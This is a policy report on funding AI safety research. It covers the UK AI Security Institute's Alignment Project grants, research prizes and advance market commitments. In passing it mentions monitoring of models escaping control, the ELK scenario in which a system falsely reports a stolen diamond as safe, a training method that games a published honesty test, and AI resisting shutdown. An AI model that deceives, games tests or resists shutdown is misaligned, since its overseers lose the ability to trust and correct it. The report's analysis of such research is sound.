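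The winning projects are unusually varied. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the method will produce.

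This variety is valuable because it brings researchers from other subjects into a field that is short of people. The research sponsors also help, since a newcomer with a good idea may not know which parts specialists have already tried.

However, the sponsors and advisers come from a small community. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. This does not mean that he influenced the decision, and LawZero would be a strong candidate in any competition. But the leading experts a funder wants as advisers, or their colleagues, will often want to apply too.

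The UK government announced grant winners in eight countries, from applicants in 42. The strongest research groups may be concentrated in those eight, or reviewers may have favoured institutions they knew. Publishing the success rate for each country would be a first step towards finding out.

### How Canada and Australia took part

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs a research programme for Canada's AI safety institute, used the Alignment Project's competition to choose four Canadians to fund under that programme. Two of them work at Amii, an institute in Alberta, which reports that each of its projects receives $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, with an option to extend for another (Amii, 2026). One project tests whether a statistical method can correct a model that starts taking undesirable shortcuts. The other adapts methods for studying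 rare events to estimate how often language models fail in ways that ordinary tests miss.

Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition in February 2026. Joining is a sensible way for a smaller country to fund safety research, since it may not have enough independent experts to judge proposals itself. A shared competition also saves researchers from writing a separate application for each government. But a promising idea that the British reviewers dislike may get no public money in any participating country.

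### The missing second round

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first winners in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. It still expected to do so in March, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI was saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

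One possible reason is that the money had run out. In February AISI said £27 million was available in total for alignment research, with another round still to come. In August it said it had awarded that same sum in the first round. If the August statement is accurate, a second round needed new money from the government or its partners.

AISI also lost many of the people who ran the programme. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, left to start a nonprofit with members of AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in mid-June, when the nonprofit was still called Sequent. The nonprofit, now called Resolution, confirms that the AISI team behind it ran the Alignment Project.

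The departures fit the timing better, because AISI knew in March how much it had awarded in February and still expected to reopen. But this is only an inference, and both explanations could be true. A new chief might have found more money, or a generous donor might have kept the programme going under new staff. In October 2026 AISI was still advertising for a senior researcher in its alignment team and inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

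Nothing comparable seems to have replaced the second round. Resolution has a small budget for grants to other groups, funded by its own grant from Coefficient Giving. Researchers who spent the spring preparing an application to AISI could apply to Resolution instead, but it is a private organisation with its own research agenda.

AISI also rejected 41 proposals after helping the applicants to develop them, and so lost a chance to use work it had already paid for. Funding all of them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million. Some presumably had serious flaws, but others may have needed only another month's work.

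### The October 2026 package

On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI itself, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The money is for testing AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The Treasury's description does not mention grants to outside researchers.

The whole package was much larger, at around £600 million according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). When the Chancellor presented his Budget four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. These totals are a poor guide to spending on safety research. The biggest item is £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.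 Another £130 million is for cyber defence, and some of the money will go to chip design and investment in British AI companies.

The package does include a £25 million challenge fund, but it is for companies and researchers working on AI and cybersecurity. The government may also support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised details in the coming months. Depending on those details, some of the money could go to the independent testing companies that Britain's AI assurance fund was supposed to help.

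### Hiring researchers or funding outsiders

The government has put £120 million into AISI, and seems to have chosen mainly to employ safety researchers rather than fund them elsewhere. AISI already has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

Government researchers can get more access to AI models than most outsiders. AISI has priority access to leading models, and in October it was evaluating the newest ones after working with their developers and the US government. A university team with a grant would usually have to wait for the public release and might never see a model's internal workings. Companies are also more willing to share a model with an institution that has strong security.

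Government researchers also find it easier than academics to influence policy, since the people negotiating it may not read even a good paper on the subject. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that within days of arriving, he was helping officials get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

Outside researchers are likely to try a wider range of ideas. Irving once thought that most of the important safety research belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this a mistake, because the companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and nobody knows whether those will be enough. A single government institute could have the same problem, because it would hire people who fit its plans, and they would share an office and a list of urgent tasks. The 60 Alignment Project teams have much less in common than the institute's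 staff would.

A government institute is freer than a company's staff to publish evidence that alignment is very difficult. Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it may find such evidence, and it thinks it could speak about it more loudly from outside. But a government institute answers to ministers who want to attract AI investment, and it may hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs for the next test.

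Hiring scarce specialists from universities and nonprofits may also add little research overall, whereas grants to mathematicians and economists bring new people into the field. But £120 million would pay for about 265 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant size, and AISI thought only 101 proposals from its first round were worth developing. AISI would have to spread the money over several rounds or accept weaker proposals.

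A grant programme also needs experts inside government. Someone has to read the applications, and the Alignment Project gave each shortlisted applicant a sponsor. If a sponsor spent just two days on each of the 101 proposals, that would be about a year of one researcher's time. When Irving and his colleagues left, AISI lost people who could do this work as well as people who could do research. (Irving left for family reasons, so his departure is not evidence that talented people dislike working for the government.)

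AISI therefore has good reason to spend most of the £120 million on its own staff, but spending all of it that way would be a mistake. Setting aside 15% would provide £18 million for outside research, roughly enough to fund all the finalists it rejected. Its own researchers could do work that needs confidential access or a quick answer for ministers, while grants could fund ideas that its staff would not have thought of.

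### Size, speed and continuity

The table compares AISI's three programmes with ARIA's.

| Programme | Budget | Size of grants | Projects | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £4 million in the first phase | About £200,000 on average | 20 | Closed to applications |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | No published list on AISI's grants page | Awards unclear |
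| Alignment Project | £27 million | About £450,000 on average | 60 | Second round unlikely in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies | At least 18 on theory alone | Open for cybersecurity |

All these sums are tiny compared with the budgets of frontier developers. Reuters notes that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, or about $33 million a day. At the exchange rate Reuters used, the entire Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, which would have covered slightly more than a day of those expenses, while the largest single grant would have covered about an hour.

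The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers. Many safety questions can also be studied with small models, and some with mathematics alone. An economist studying incentives can do a lot with £450,000. But a team that wants to know whether a safety method still works on the most advanced models cannot train one, and must rely on a developer for access. Even Resolution, which originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, does not plan any large training runs. Grants of this size therefore suit early ideas, and none of these programmes guarantees that a developer will test the best ones at full scale.

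The grants were also slower than AISI had planned. The Alignment Project's deadline was September 10, 2025, and AISI intended to notify applicants between November 5 and 19. It announced the winners in February 2026, three months after the later date, although it may have told them privately before then. AISI's guidance allows two weeks to sign the agreement and about two more to start. A team that learned of its award in February would start in March and receive its first monthly payment in April, seven months after the deadline. If a developer's computing budget grew at Anthropic's recent pace, it would more than double in that time.

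Coefficient Giving decided on Resolution in six weeks, much faster than AISI, but it was considering a single organisation with well-known founders, whereas AISI had to compare hundreds of unfamiliar applicants and satisfy several funders. Running an open competition accounts for some of the difference in speed. Still, most of AISI's delay came after it had cut the field to 101, so the number of applications does not fully explain it.

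The programmes' lack of continuity may do more harm than the delays. A professor who wants to move into AI safety has to take on students for three or four years, and will hesitate if the money lasts for only one. The two Canadian projects at Amii have only a year of guaranteed funding. AISI's change of plan over the summer has probably also made its next promise less convincing. A small competition that opens on the same date every year might attract more people to the field than a large one that may not be repeated.

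### What the grants have achieved

It is too early to judge most of the projects. A one-year Alignment Project grant that started in March 2026 would end in March 2027. AISI will then ask for a final report and check whether the team met the agreed outcomes. A team can meet those outcomes, for example by delivering the papers it promised, without making any AI system safer.

A better sign would be a developer or testing organisation adopting a method that came from a grant. The closest example in AISI's record is its own staff's work on AI control. Irving recalls that when they began, no developer had put control measures in place, so they had to build imaginary defences and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring for signs that a model is escaping control. AISI's research may have contributed, but other groups were working on the same problem, and the companies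 had their own reasons to act as their models became more capable.

Even without a lottery, AISI could learn more from the Alignment Project by following the 41 rejected finalists as well as the 60 winners. Both groups passed the first stage and had help from a sponsor, so they should be fairly similar, though reviewers presumably thought the winners' proposals were better. With so few teams, the comparison could detect only a large effect. If half of the rejected finalists were still in the field after three years, about 70% of the winners would have to still be there to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

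## The record of prizes

Private funders were offering prizes for AI safety research by 2017, several years before governments made grants for it. Most of the contests have been small, and their results don't show what the entrants would have done without a prize. Good evidence on that question is scarce in other fields too, and the best study is about farm machinery. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found little such evidence in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes, describes the evidence as still emerging, partly because each prize is tailored to its own problem.

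### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted, and engineers then tested the entries, often on working farms. Inventors entered 15,032 machines, and the society made 1,986 awards.

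From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed cycle, regardless of what inventors were doing. Favoring machines that were already improving quickly would have made the prizes look more effective than they were. For those years, Brunt and colleagues estimate that a gold medal raised the number of patents in its category by 12% to 16%, while doubling the cash raised it by less than 1%. They found no clear effect on patents over the whole century, so the main result depends on 17 years and a handful of gold medals.

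Inventors may also have switched to the prize categories from other work. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in the 2011 version of their study that this could not explain the rise in patents, but in the published version (2012) they say that switching explains part of the rise. Such switching reduces the benefit of a prize for farm machinery, but it could be the whole purpose of a prize for AI safety if the people who switch would otherwise have made models more capable.

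The cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the price of one winning machine. Inventors entered largely because a prize was good advertising. When the society doubled the number of cash prizes in a category, entries rose by 23%, but raising the prizes' average value did not attract more entrants. Kudymowa and colleagues also conclude that prestige is a stronger incentive than money.

The society's medals were valuable because thousands of farmers wanted to know which machine to buy. A safety researcher has few customers to impress, although an award from a respected body could still lead to a job or a grant. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored that society's prizes. This is less of a problem for safety methods that have no market, because patenting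 them would not be profitable.

The society's trials cost far more than its prizes. It paid out about £13,300 in cash over the century, at 1871 prices, but by 1878 the trials were costing about £2,000 a year, so seven years of trials cost more than all the cash prizes together. This expense was a major reason the society later held fewer contests. A government planning a safety prize should probably expect to spend more on testing entries than on the prize itself.

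### Many entrants and one winner

Wright warned that a prize may attract too many teams. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured the effect of contest size using 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems quickly. The site put entrants into groups, usually of 15 to 20, and the exact size varied largely by chance because some entrants did not show up.

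Each extra competitor lowered the group's average score by 4.6 points, so five more lowered it by about 8%. People seem to try less hard when they are less likely to win. But the group's best score hardly changed, because more competitors also meant more chances of a very good solution. Each extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5 points on problems of a single standard type, but raised it by about 2 on problems that combined several fields, such as geometry and graph theory.

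An open contest therefore suits problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as many in exploratory safety research. A few invited teams would probably do better at routine improvements to an existing tool. But the TopCoder results come from short online contests, in which entrants who don't win lose very little.

Losing a large technology prize can cost millions. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight. That is nearly $4 million per team, for an average expected prize of about $385,000. The sponsor paid only $10 million, but the cost to society included all 26 attempts. In Xconomy (2009), Lakhani says that entrants in most contests spend far more than they can win back, and that they also compete for status, to learn and to have fun. Those motives can justify spending a weekend on a problem, but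 a nonprofit that must pay four salaries for two years needs funding up front.

### Knowing what to ask for

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares the theory of prizes with an actual prize, a $10 million contest for efficient cars. According to MIT News, the winning cars had to travel the equivalent of more than 100 miles per gallon and be suitable for commercial-scale manufacture. Engineers can measure fuel use on a track, but someone has to judge whether a company could make and sell thousands of the cars.

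The organisers of the car contest needed to know what makes a good car, though not whether the best one would run on petrol or batteries. *Intellectual Property versus Prizes* (Roin, 2014) quotes Murray and colleagues' conclusion that writing the criteria is "not nearly as clear or simple" as theorists and advocates had assumed. Some aspects of performance cannot be measured or foreseen, and others change during the contest. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) uses the same contest to identify the problems of running a prize well.

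A government offering a safety prize can likewise leave the choice between interpretability and AI control to researchers, whereas with grants it would have to choose itself. But it must describe a safer system precisely enough to recognise one, and the farm prizes suggest that this matters more than getting the amount of money exactly right.

### What AI contests have asked for

The table shows six contests on AI safety and security. Only the AI Cyber Challenge relied mainly on an objective test. The Inverse Scaling Prize combined measurement with judgement, and the others relied on judges.

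| Contest | What it asked for | Entries | Awards | How it chose winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | Work on AI alignment | Over 40 | $15,000 to six winners | Judges |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | A way to train models to report what they know | 197 | $274,000 in 56 awards | Judges looking for counterexamples |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | Tasks that larger language models do worse | Nearly 100 | $55,000 of a possible $250,000 | Measured results, then judges |
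| SafeBench (2024–25) | New tests for AI risks | – | $250,000 in eight awards | Judges |
| OpenAI's red-teaming contest (2025) | Unknown flaws in one of its models | Over 600 | $500,000 | Judges |
| AI Cyber Challenge (2023–25) | Software that finds and fixes security flaws | About 40 teams | $29.5 million | Mostly automatic scoring |

The contest on latent knowledge was the closest to exploratory research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, asked entrants to imagine an AI system guarding a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information that the diamond is gone but still report that the diamond is safe, because people watching the video graded its answers during training. Entrants had to propose a training method that would make the system report that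 information.

Entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could win money without solving the whole problem. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every known counterexample, so that the judges had to invent a new one to defeat it, and could earn $50,000 if defeating it took a new idea (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). In the first round, eight of 25 entrants shared $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end, ARC had awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

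Nobody won $50,000, and the judges found counterexamples even to the main winning strategies. The problem stayed open, and the centre turned to a different mathematical question that it considered central to solving it. But one of the contest's main aims was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. The contest attracted nearly 200 proposals, and its awards together cost less than half as much as an average grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

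This kind of attention may not last. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement* that the first AI Alignment Prize drew so many good entries that they paid out three times what they had planned. A later round drew about 30 fewer entries. The novelty may have worn off, or the polish of the winning entries may have discouraged beginners.

The AI Alignment Awards, which began in 2022, also relied on judges. They offered up to $100,000 for work on each of two problems that have no agreed test: models that learn the wrong goal from their training, and AI systems that resist being shut down.

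The Inverse Scaling Prize sought tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, which would suggest that progress in AI was creating new faults. The organisers could measure this by running each proposed task on models of different sizes. Eleven tasks won the smallest prize, $5,000, and none won a larger one. Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on a much bigger model and found that only four still showed the pattern. The original measurements were accurate for the models of the time but poorly predicted how the next generation would perform.

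SafeBench rewarded new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety awarded three first prizes of $50,000 each and five smaller prizes averaging $20,000. Benchmarks suit a prize because judges can examine the finished product. However, academics already build them to publish papers, so some of the winners would probably have done the work anyway.

Judges can also reward conclusions that go against the funder's views. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to challenge its own views on AI. One of the second prizes, worth $37,500, went to an essay arguing that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default. A company that funds research with the help of a tax credit has less reason to pay for work that disputes its views.

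New safety prizes from 2026 are hard to find. In Britain, ARIA's Scaling Trust programme includes both an Arena and ordinary research funding, so it may produce some evidence on how the two work together.

### The government's largest contest

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to find software that could detect and repair security flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, it planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of them and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

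DARPA paid out about 70% of the money before the final. It gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part and the seven finalists $2 million each, then divided $8.5 million among the top three teams. AI companies also let the teams use their models for free.

The contest shows that a government can run a large prize with an objective test in a fast-moving field. But software security is unusually easy to score. A team can prove it has found a flaw by supplying an input that crashes the program, and the organisers can check a repair by running the program again. Researchers have no equivalent proof that an AI model has stopped deceiving people. Like ARIA's recent work, the prize paid for AI that protects other software rather than for ways to control AI.

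### How a bad method could win

A funder could offer a $10 million prize for a training method that makes a model more honest. Suppose the model gives deliberately false answers in 20% of conversations. To win, an entrant would have to reduce this to below 2% in a published test of 1,000 conversations.

| Training method | False answers in the test | False answers in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
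| A teaches the model to behave well in conversations like those in the test | 1% | 20% |
| B makes the model more honest everywhere | 5% | 5% |

Method A wins although it makes no difference to users, while Method B gets nothing despite removing three-quarters of the false answers. The team behind A need not have cheated on purpose, because trying hundreds of versions and keeping whichever scored best on the published test could easily produce a model that had learned the test. Another team could win with a model that replies "I am not sure" to everything, so the criteria must also measure whether the model is still useful.

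The obvious remedy is a hidden test of new conversations written by people who have no contact with the entrants. Method A would then score 20% and lose. B would still not win, so the government might also lower its target or pay in proportion to the improvement. Somebody has to write the hidden test, keep it secret and replace it, because every score gives entrants a clue about its contents. In 2025, ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles and is unconnected with the Alignment Research Center, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team. A safety prize might allow each team only two or three scored attempts.

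A bad method can pass by chance even when nobody learns the test. A method with a true rate of 2.5% should fail, but it would pass a test of 1,000 random conversations about 13% of the time. If ten teams entered different methods of this quality, at least one would pass about 75% of the time. Requiring winners to pass a second hidden test reduces this to about 16%, but it doubles the cost of testing and rejects more good work. A method with a true rate of 1.5% would pass one test 88% of the time but both only 77% of the time.

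Staged awards, like DARPA's, let the organisers fix a test before they have paid out most of the money. If A won $500,000 in the first stage, the judges could study how it worked and write a better test for the second. The government would lose the $500,000, and the contest would take longer. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years from announcement to final, and a safety prize that took as long might end up testing methods on obsolete models.

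Judges could instead have the power to refuse a prize to an entry that meets the wording of the criteria but not their purpose. The Royal Agricultural Society's judges used their discretion well in 1877, when they withheld a gold medal for a machine that ties sheaves of corn because none of the entries was effective enough. A year later they gave it to an improved model. But discretion also creates uncertainty for entrants. In the 1750s John Harrison solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, but a dispute over the conditions of the British government's £20,000 prize left him still waiting for part of the money in 1773. Investors will be reluctant to back a safety team if a panel can refuse to pay after the team has passed the test.

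A government could also set the reward after seeing how useful an invention proved. Roin notes that officials often cannot foresee valuable inventions and so cannot announce prizes for them. For AI safety, they might pay for methods that developers were still using three years later. Continued use is much harder to fake than a test score, but researchers would have to wait years for an uncertain sum. The government would also be tempted to underpay them once they had spent their own money.

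### Who can afford to enter

Anyone with time to think could enter the contest on latent knowledge, because entries were ideas. But if a prize were offered for making the most advanced models safer, most of the serious entrants would be the companies that built those models, because outsiders have little access to them. These companies are also the entrants most likely to pay for the work without a prize.

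Organisers can attract more entrants by choosing a problem that costs less to work on. In OpenAI's red-teaming contest, people looked for ways to make a model misbehave, and anyone could download the model. Durner, an entrant, reports that the contest received more than 600 submissions, that jurors volunteered from frontier labs, and that fifteen teams later presented their work. The best entry in the ARC Prize contest solved 24% of the puzzles for about 20 cents each, which a small team can easily afford, but this was not good enough for the grand prize, which nobody won that year. For safety research, the drawback is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, as the Inverse Scaling results suggest.

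The alternative is to give promising outsiders money, computing power and access to advanced models. DARPA did part of this by paying small companies. But officials then have to decide which teams deserve help, so running the prize starts to require the same judgements as awarding a grant.

### When entries cost almost nothing

AI-written proposals, already a problem for grant agencies, also make judged contests harder to run. If a judge needs two hours for each proposal, the 197 entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest on latent knowledge would take one person about ten weeks, and 2,000 entries would take about two years. The Center also offered to comment on rough outlines before submission. This was generous to beginners, but few organisers would have time to do it if AI wrote most of the outlines.

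Automatic scoring works better for large numbers of entries, but each extra entry is another chance for a bad method to pass by luck. Extra entries may also add few new approaches. The benefit in the TopCoder contests came from different people trying different approaches, whereas a thousand proposals from the same language model may contain only a few distinct ideas.

A limit on entries per team helps only if the organisers can stop people from registering under several names. The Royal Agricultural Society instead charged outsiders a fee to enter and returned the money if the machine was genuinely new, even if it did not work. A safety prize could take a $200 deposit on the same terms. Someone who submitted 500 worthless proposals would lose $100,000, while a serious entrant who failed would lose nothing. The judges would still have to decide which entries were serious, but that takes much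 less time than deciding which is best. The organisers should waive the deposit for students and others who cannot spare $200.

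## The record of advance market commitments

The best-documented advance market commitment (AMC) paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. A vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and others suited to the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. But manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who could not afford the vaccines. Five governments and the Gates Foundation therefore pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price.

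### How the vaccine contract worked

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, ran the scheme. A specification set minimum technical criteria, including which strains a vaccine had to cover, and an independent committee decided whether each product met them. According to Gavi's *How it works*, a manufacturer then had to promise a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion proportional to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year.

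A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. Over ten years it would sell 500 million doses at an average of $4.25, including the top-up. Gavi paid the basic $3.50, with recipient countries contributing part of it. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' pledges, so manufacturers did not have to trust six donors to keep paying for a decade.

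### Why the price has to be binding

Suppose a factory costs $300 million and can make 300 million doses for another $1 each. The company needs $2 a dose to break even. Once the company has built the factory, however, a large buyer can offer $1.10, and the company will lose less by accepting than by leaving the factory idle. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract that fixes the price at $2 before construction starts solves it, as long as the buyer cannot back out.

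Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of an AMC around this problem. They had found in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that a binding price is not always enough. If the fund had simply added $3.50 to the price of every dose, the money would have run out after about 430 million doses. A sole supplier would have collected the same total whatever its capacity, in just under nine years at 50 million doses a year or just over two years at 200 million.

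All three economists belonged to a group that advised on the vaccine scheme. Gavi's *Economic Expert Group (EEG) report* warned that the original design was unlikely to add much manufacturing capacity, and recommended asking companies to commit to a level of supply. It said companies might refuse unless donors took on some of the risk of weak demand, for example by paying more of the reward early. The final contract tied each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised and paid the top-up on the first doses.

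### Products close to market and products far from it

The vaccine was nearly finished when the AMC began, so the donors mainly had to persuade companies to produce enough of it. An AMC for a malaria vaccine in the early 2000s, when nobody had a good one, would mainly have had to persuade companies to do research. Kremer and colleagues argue that the two cases need different contracts.

| | Close to market | Far from market |
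|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build enough capacity | Get companies to do the research |
| What companies know better than the funder | Their production costs | Their chances of success |
| What the reward must cover | The factory | The research, including failed attempts |
| Number of suppliers | Several, for competition and secure supply | Perhaps one, since sharing the fund weakens the incentive to be first |
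| Should users pay part of the price? | Less important, because buyers already understand the product | Yes, to show that they want a product that meets the specification |

A company may need a much larger reward to develop a new product than to manufacture an existing one. If research costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of success, a successful company must earn $500 million above its production costs for the attempt to break even on average. A company whose product already works needs only enough to pay for the factory.

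Kremer and colleagues suspect that AMCs for distant products would do more good overall. But politicians may prefer a product that is almost ready, because a distant one may not arrive until they have left office. One suggested solution is to announce several AMCs together, some for quick results and others for ambitious long-term goals.

### What the vaccine scheme delivered

Supply of pneumococcal vaccine to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses a year in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to the scheme's final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2018 nearly half of the children in these countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives.

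Supporters sometimes credit the AMC with all 700,000, but some children would have received the vaccine without it. To estimate how many, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised. The effect is large, but the estimate depends on a comparison with a single vaccine, made by people who helped to design the AMC. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of the paper, called for more checks on the estimates.

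The final evaluators, who interviewed 71 experts and used three comparison vaccines, also found that countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine faster. However, Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine in 2006, before the AMC existed, and officials in the recipient countries knew little about the AMC when they chose to adopt the vaccine. The two main manufacturers, Pfizer and GSK, invested about $500 million in capacity but had planned at least part of this investment before the AMC started. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, also credited other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

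The AMC probably increased supply, although nobody can say by how much. Its effect on research was much weaker. The final evaluators found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines. The Serum Institute of India released a cheaper vaccine five years later than planners had expected, and it had also received substantial push funding. The clearest technical gain was in packaging, where Pfizer and GSK developed four-dose vials that cut the cost of each dose. The weak effect on research is discouraging for AI safety, where research is usually the hard part and making another copy of a program costs almost nothing.

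### Whether the donors overpaid

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines, thinks the scheme was too generous. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute received $75 million. The companies did not disclose their costs, so the designers set the price without knowing how much profit it allowed. Supply still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. MSF blames this partly on demand forecasts that were too low, but the final evaluators thought Gavi's forecasts were consistently too high and manufacturers had stopped trusting them.

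The price fell slowly. Pfizer and GSK had come down to about $2.90 a dose by 2020. The Serum Institute then agreed to supply its vaccine for $2, 43% below the starting price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). The subsidy had given companies little reason to undercut each other, because it depended on how many doses they supplied, not on the price.

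Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been far worse than offering too much. Overpaying might waste $1.50 a dose, but if the company refuses to take part, children go without a vaccine worth many times its price. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. That percentage depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the savings. Lower-income countries in the Americas, outside the scheme, were paying $12 or more.

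The donors were right to leave a margin for error, given how little they knew, but they could have asked for cost data before deciding how large to make it. Kremer and colleagues themselves think at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less. A government that set a price for safety tools would know even less than the donors did, because nobody has sold such tools in large numbers.

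### Carbon removal and Covid vaccines

Frontier, which Stripe and other companies launched in 2022, is an AMC for technologies that permanently remove carbon dioxide from the air. Its founders pledged $925 million, when the world had spent only about $30 million on such removal, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. In 2023 they signed a contract to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes by 2030, or about $470 a tonne. The $925 million is therefore a budget for purchases over several years, and neither the pledge nor a signed contract proves that a company has removed any carbon.

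Like AI safety, carbon removal mostly benefits people who do not pay for it. But it has a natural unit, the tonne. Two tonnes are worth twice as much as one, so a buyer can pay by the tonne if it can check that the carbon stays out of the air. Frontier's own money can support the industry for only a few years, so it is also campaigning for government policies that would create a lasting market after 2030.

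Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, combined purchase promises with push funding. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Moderna was much smaller, had no product on the market and, unlike Pfizer, could not afford to risk its own money. It therefore received up to $955 million for development as well as an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) studies Warp Speed alongside the pneumococcal scheme and concludes that AMCs are promising but need to be combined with other kinds of support.

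Operation Warp Speed is weak evidence that purchase promises work on their own. Companies were also responding to development grants, an emergency and near-certain demand from every rich country, and no AI safety tool has comparable demand.

### What a government could buy for AI safety

Independent evaluations of AI systems are the most plausible product. Thousands of hospitals, banks and public bodies could use them. More evaluations are useful only up to a point, because if 300 hospitals use the same chatbot for the same purpose, one good evaluation can serve them all. A government should therefore pay for each distinct system and use evaluated, and require the evaluator to share the results with later users.

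Specifying a good evaluation is harder. Open Philanthropy warned that the way developers and researchers evaluate AI was not mature enough for governments to rely on. It wanted tests that could show when a model is seriously dangerous, whereas most existing tests could at best show when it is not. A contract can still cover narrower problems, such as a medical assistant giving unsafe advice or leaking patients' records, because examiners can plant those faults and see who finds them.

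Tools that explain a model's internal workings are a poor fit for AMCs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests using AMCs for interpretability and making federal agencies the first buyers. But it also says that standard measures of interpretability might be premature, so officials could not yet write the specification an AMC needs. The most important users would be the few companies that train frontier models, though other researchers could use the tools on models that anyone can download.

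The number of copies sold matters little for a tool that costs nothing to copy. If it costs $20 million to develop, a promise to buy 1,000 copies at $20,000 each is in effect a $20 million prize paid in instalments. Paying per copy ties the reward to real use only if users pay part of the price themselves. Otherwise, an AI developer friendly with the inventor could install the tool so that the inventor receives the subsidy, and never look at the results.

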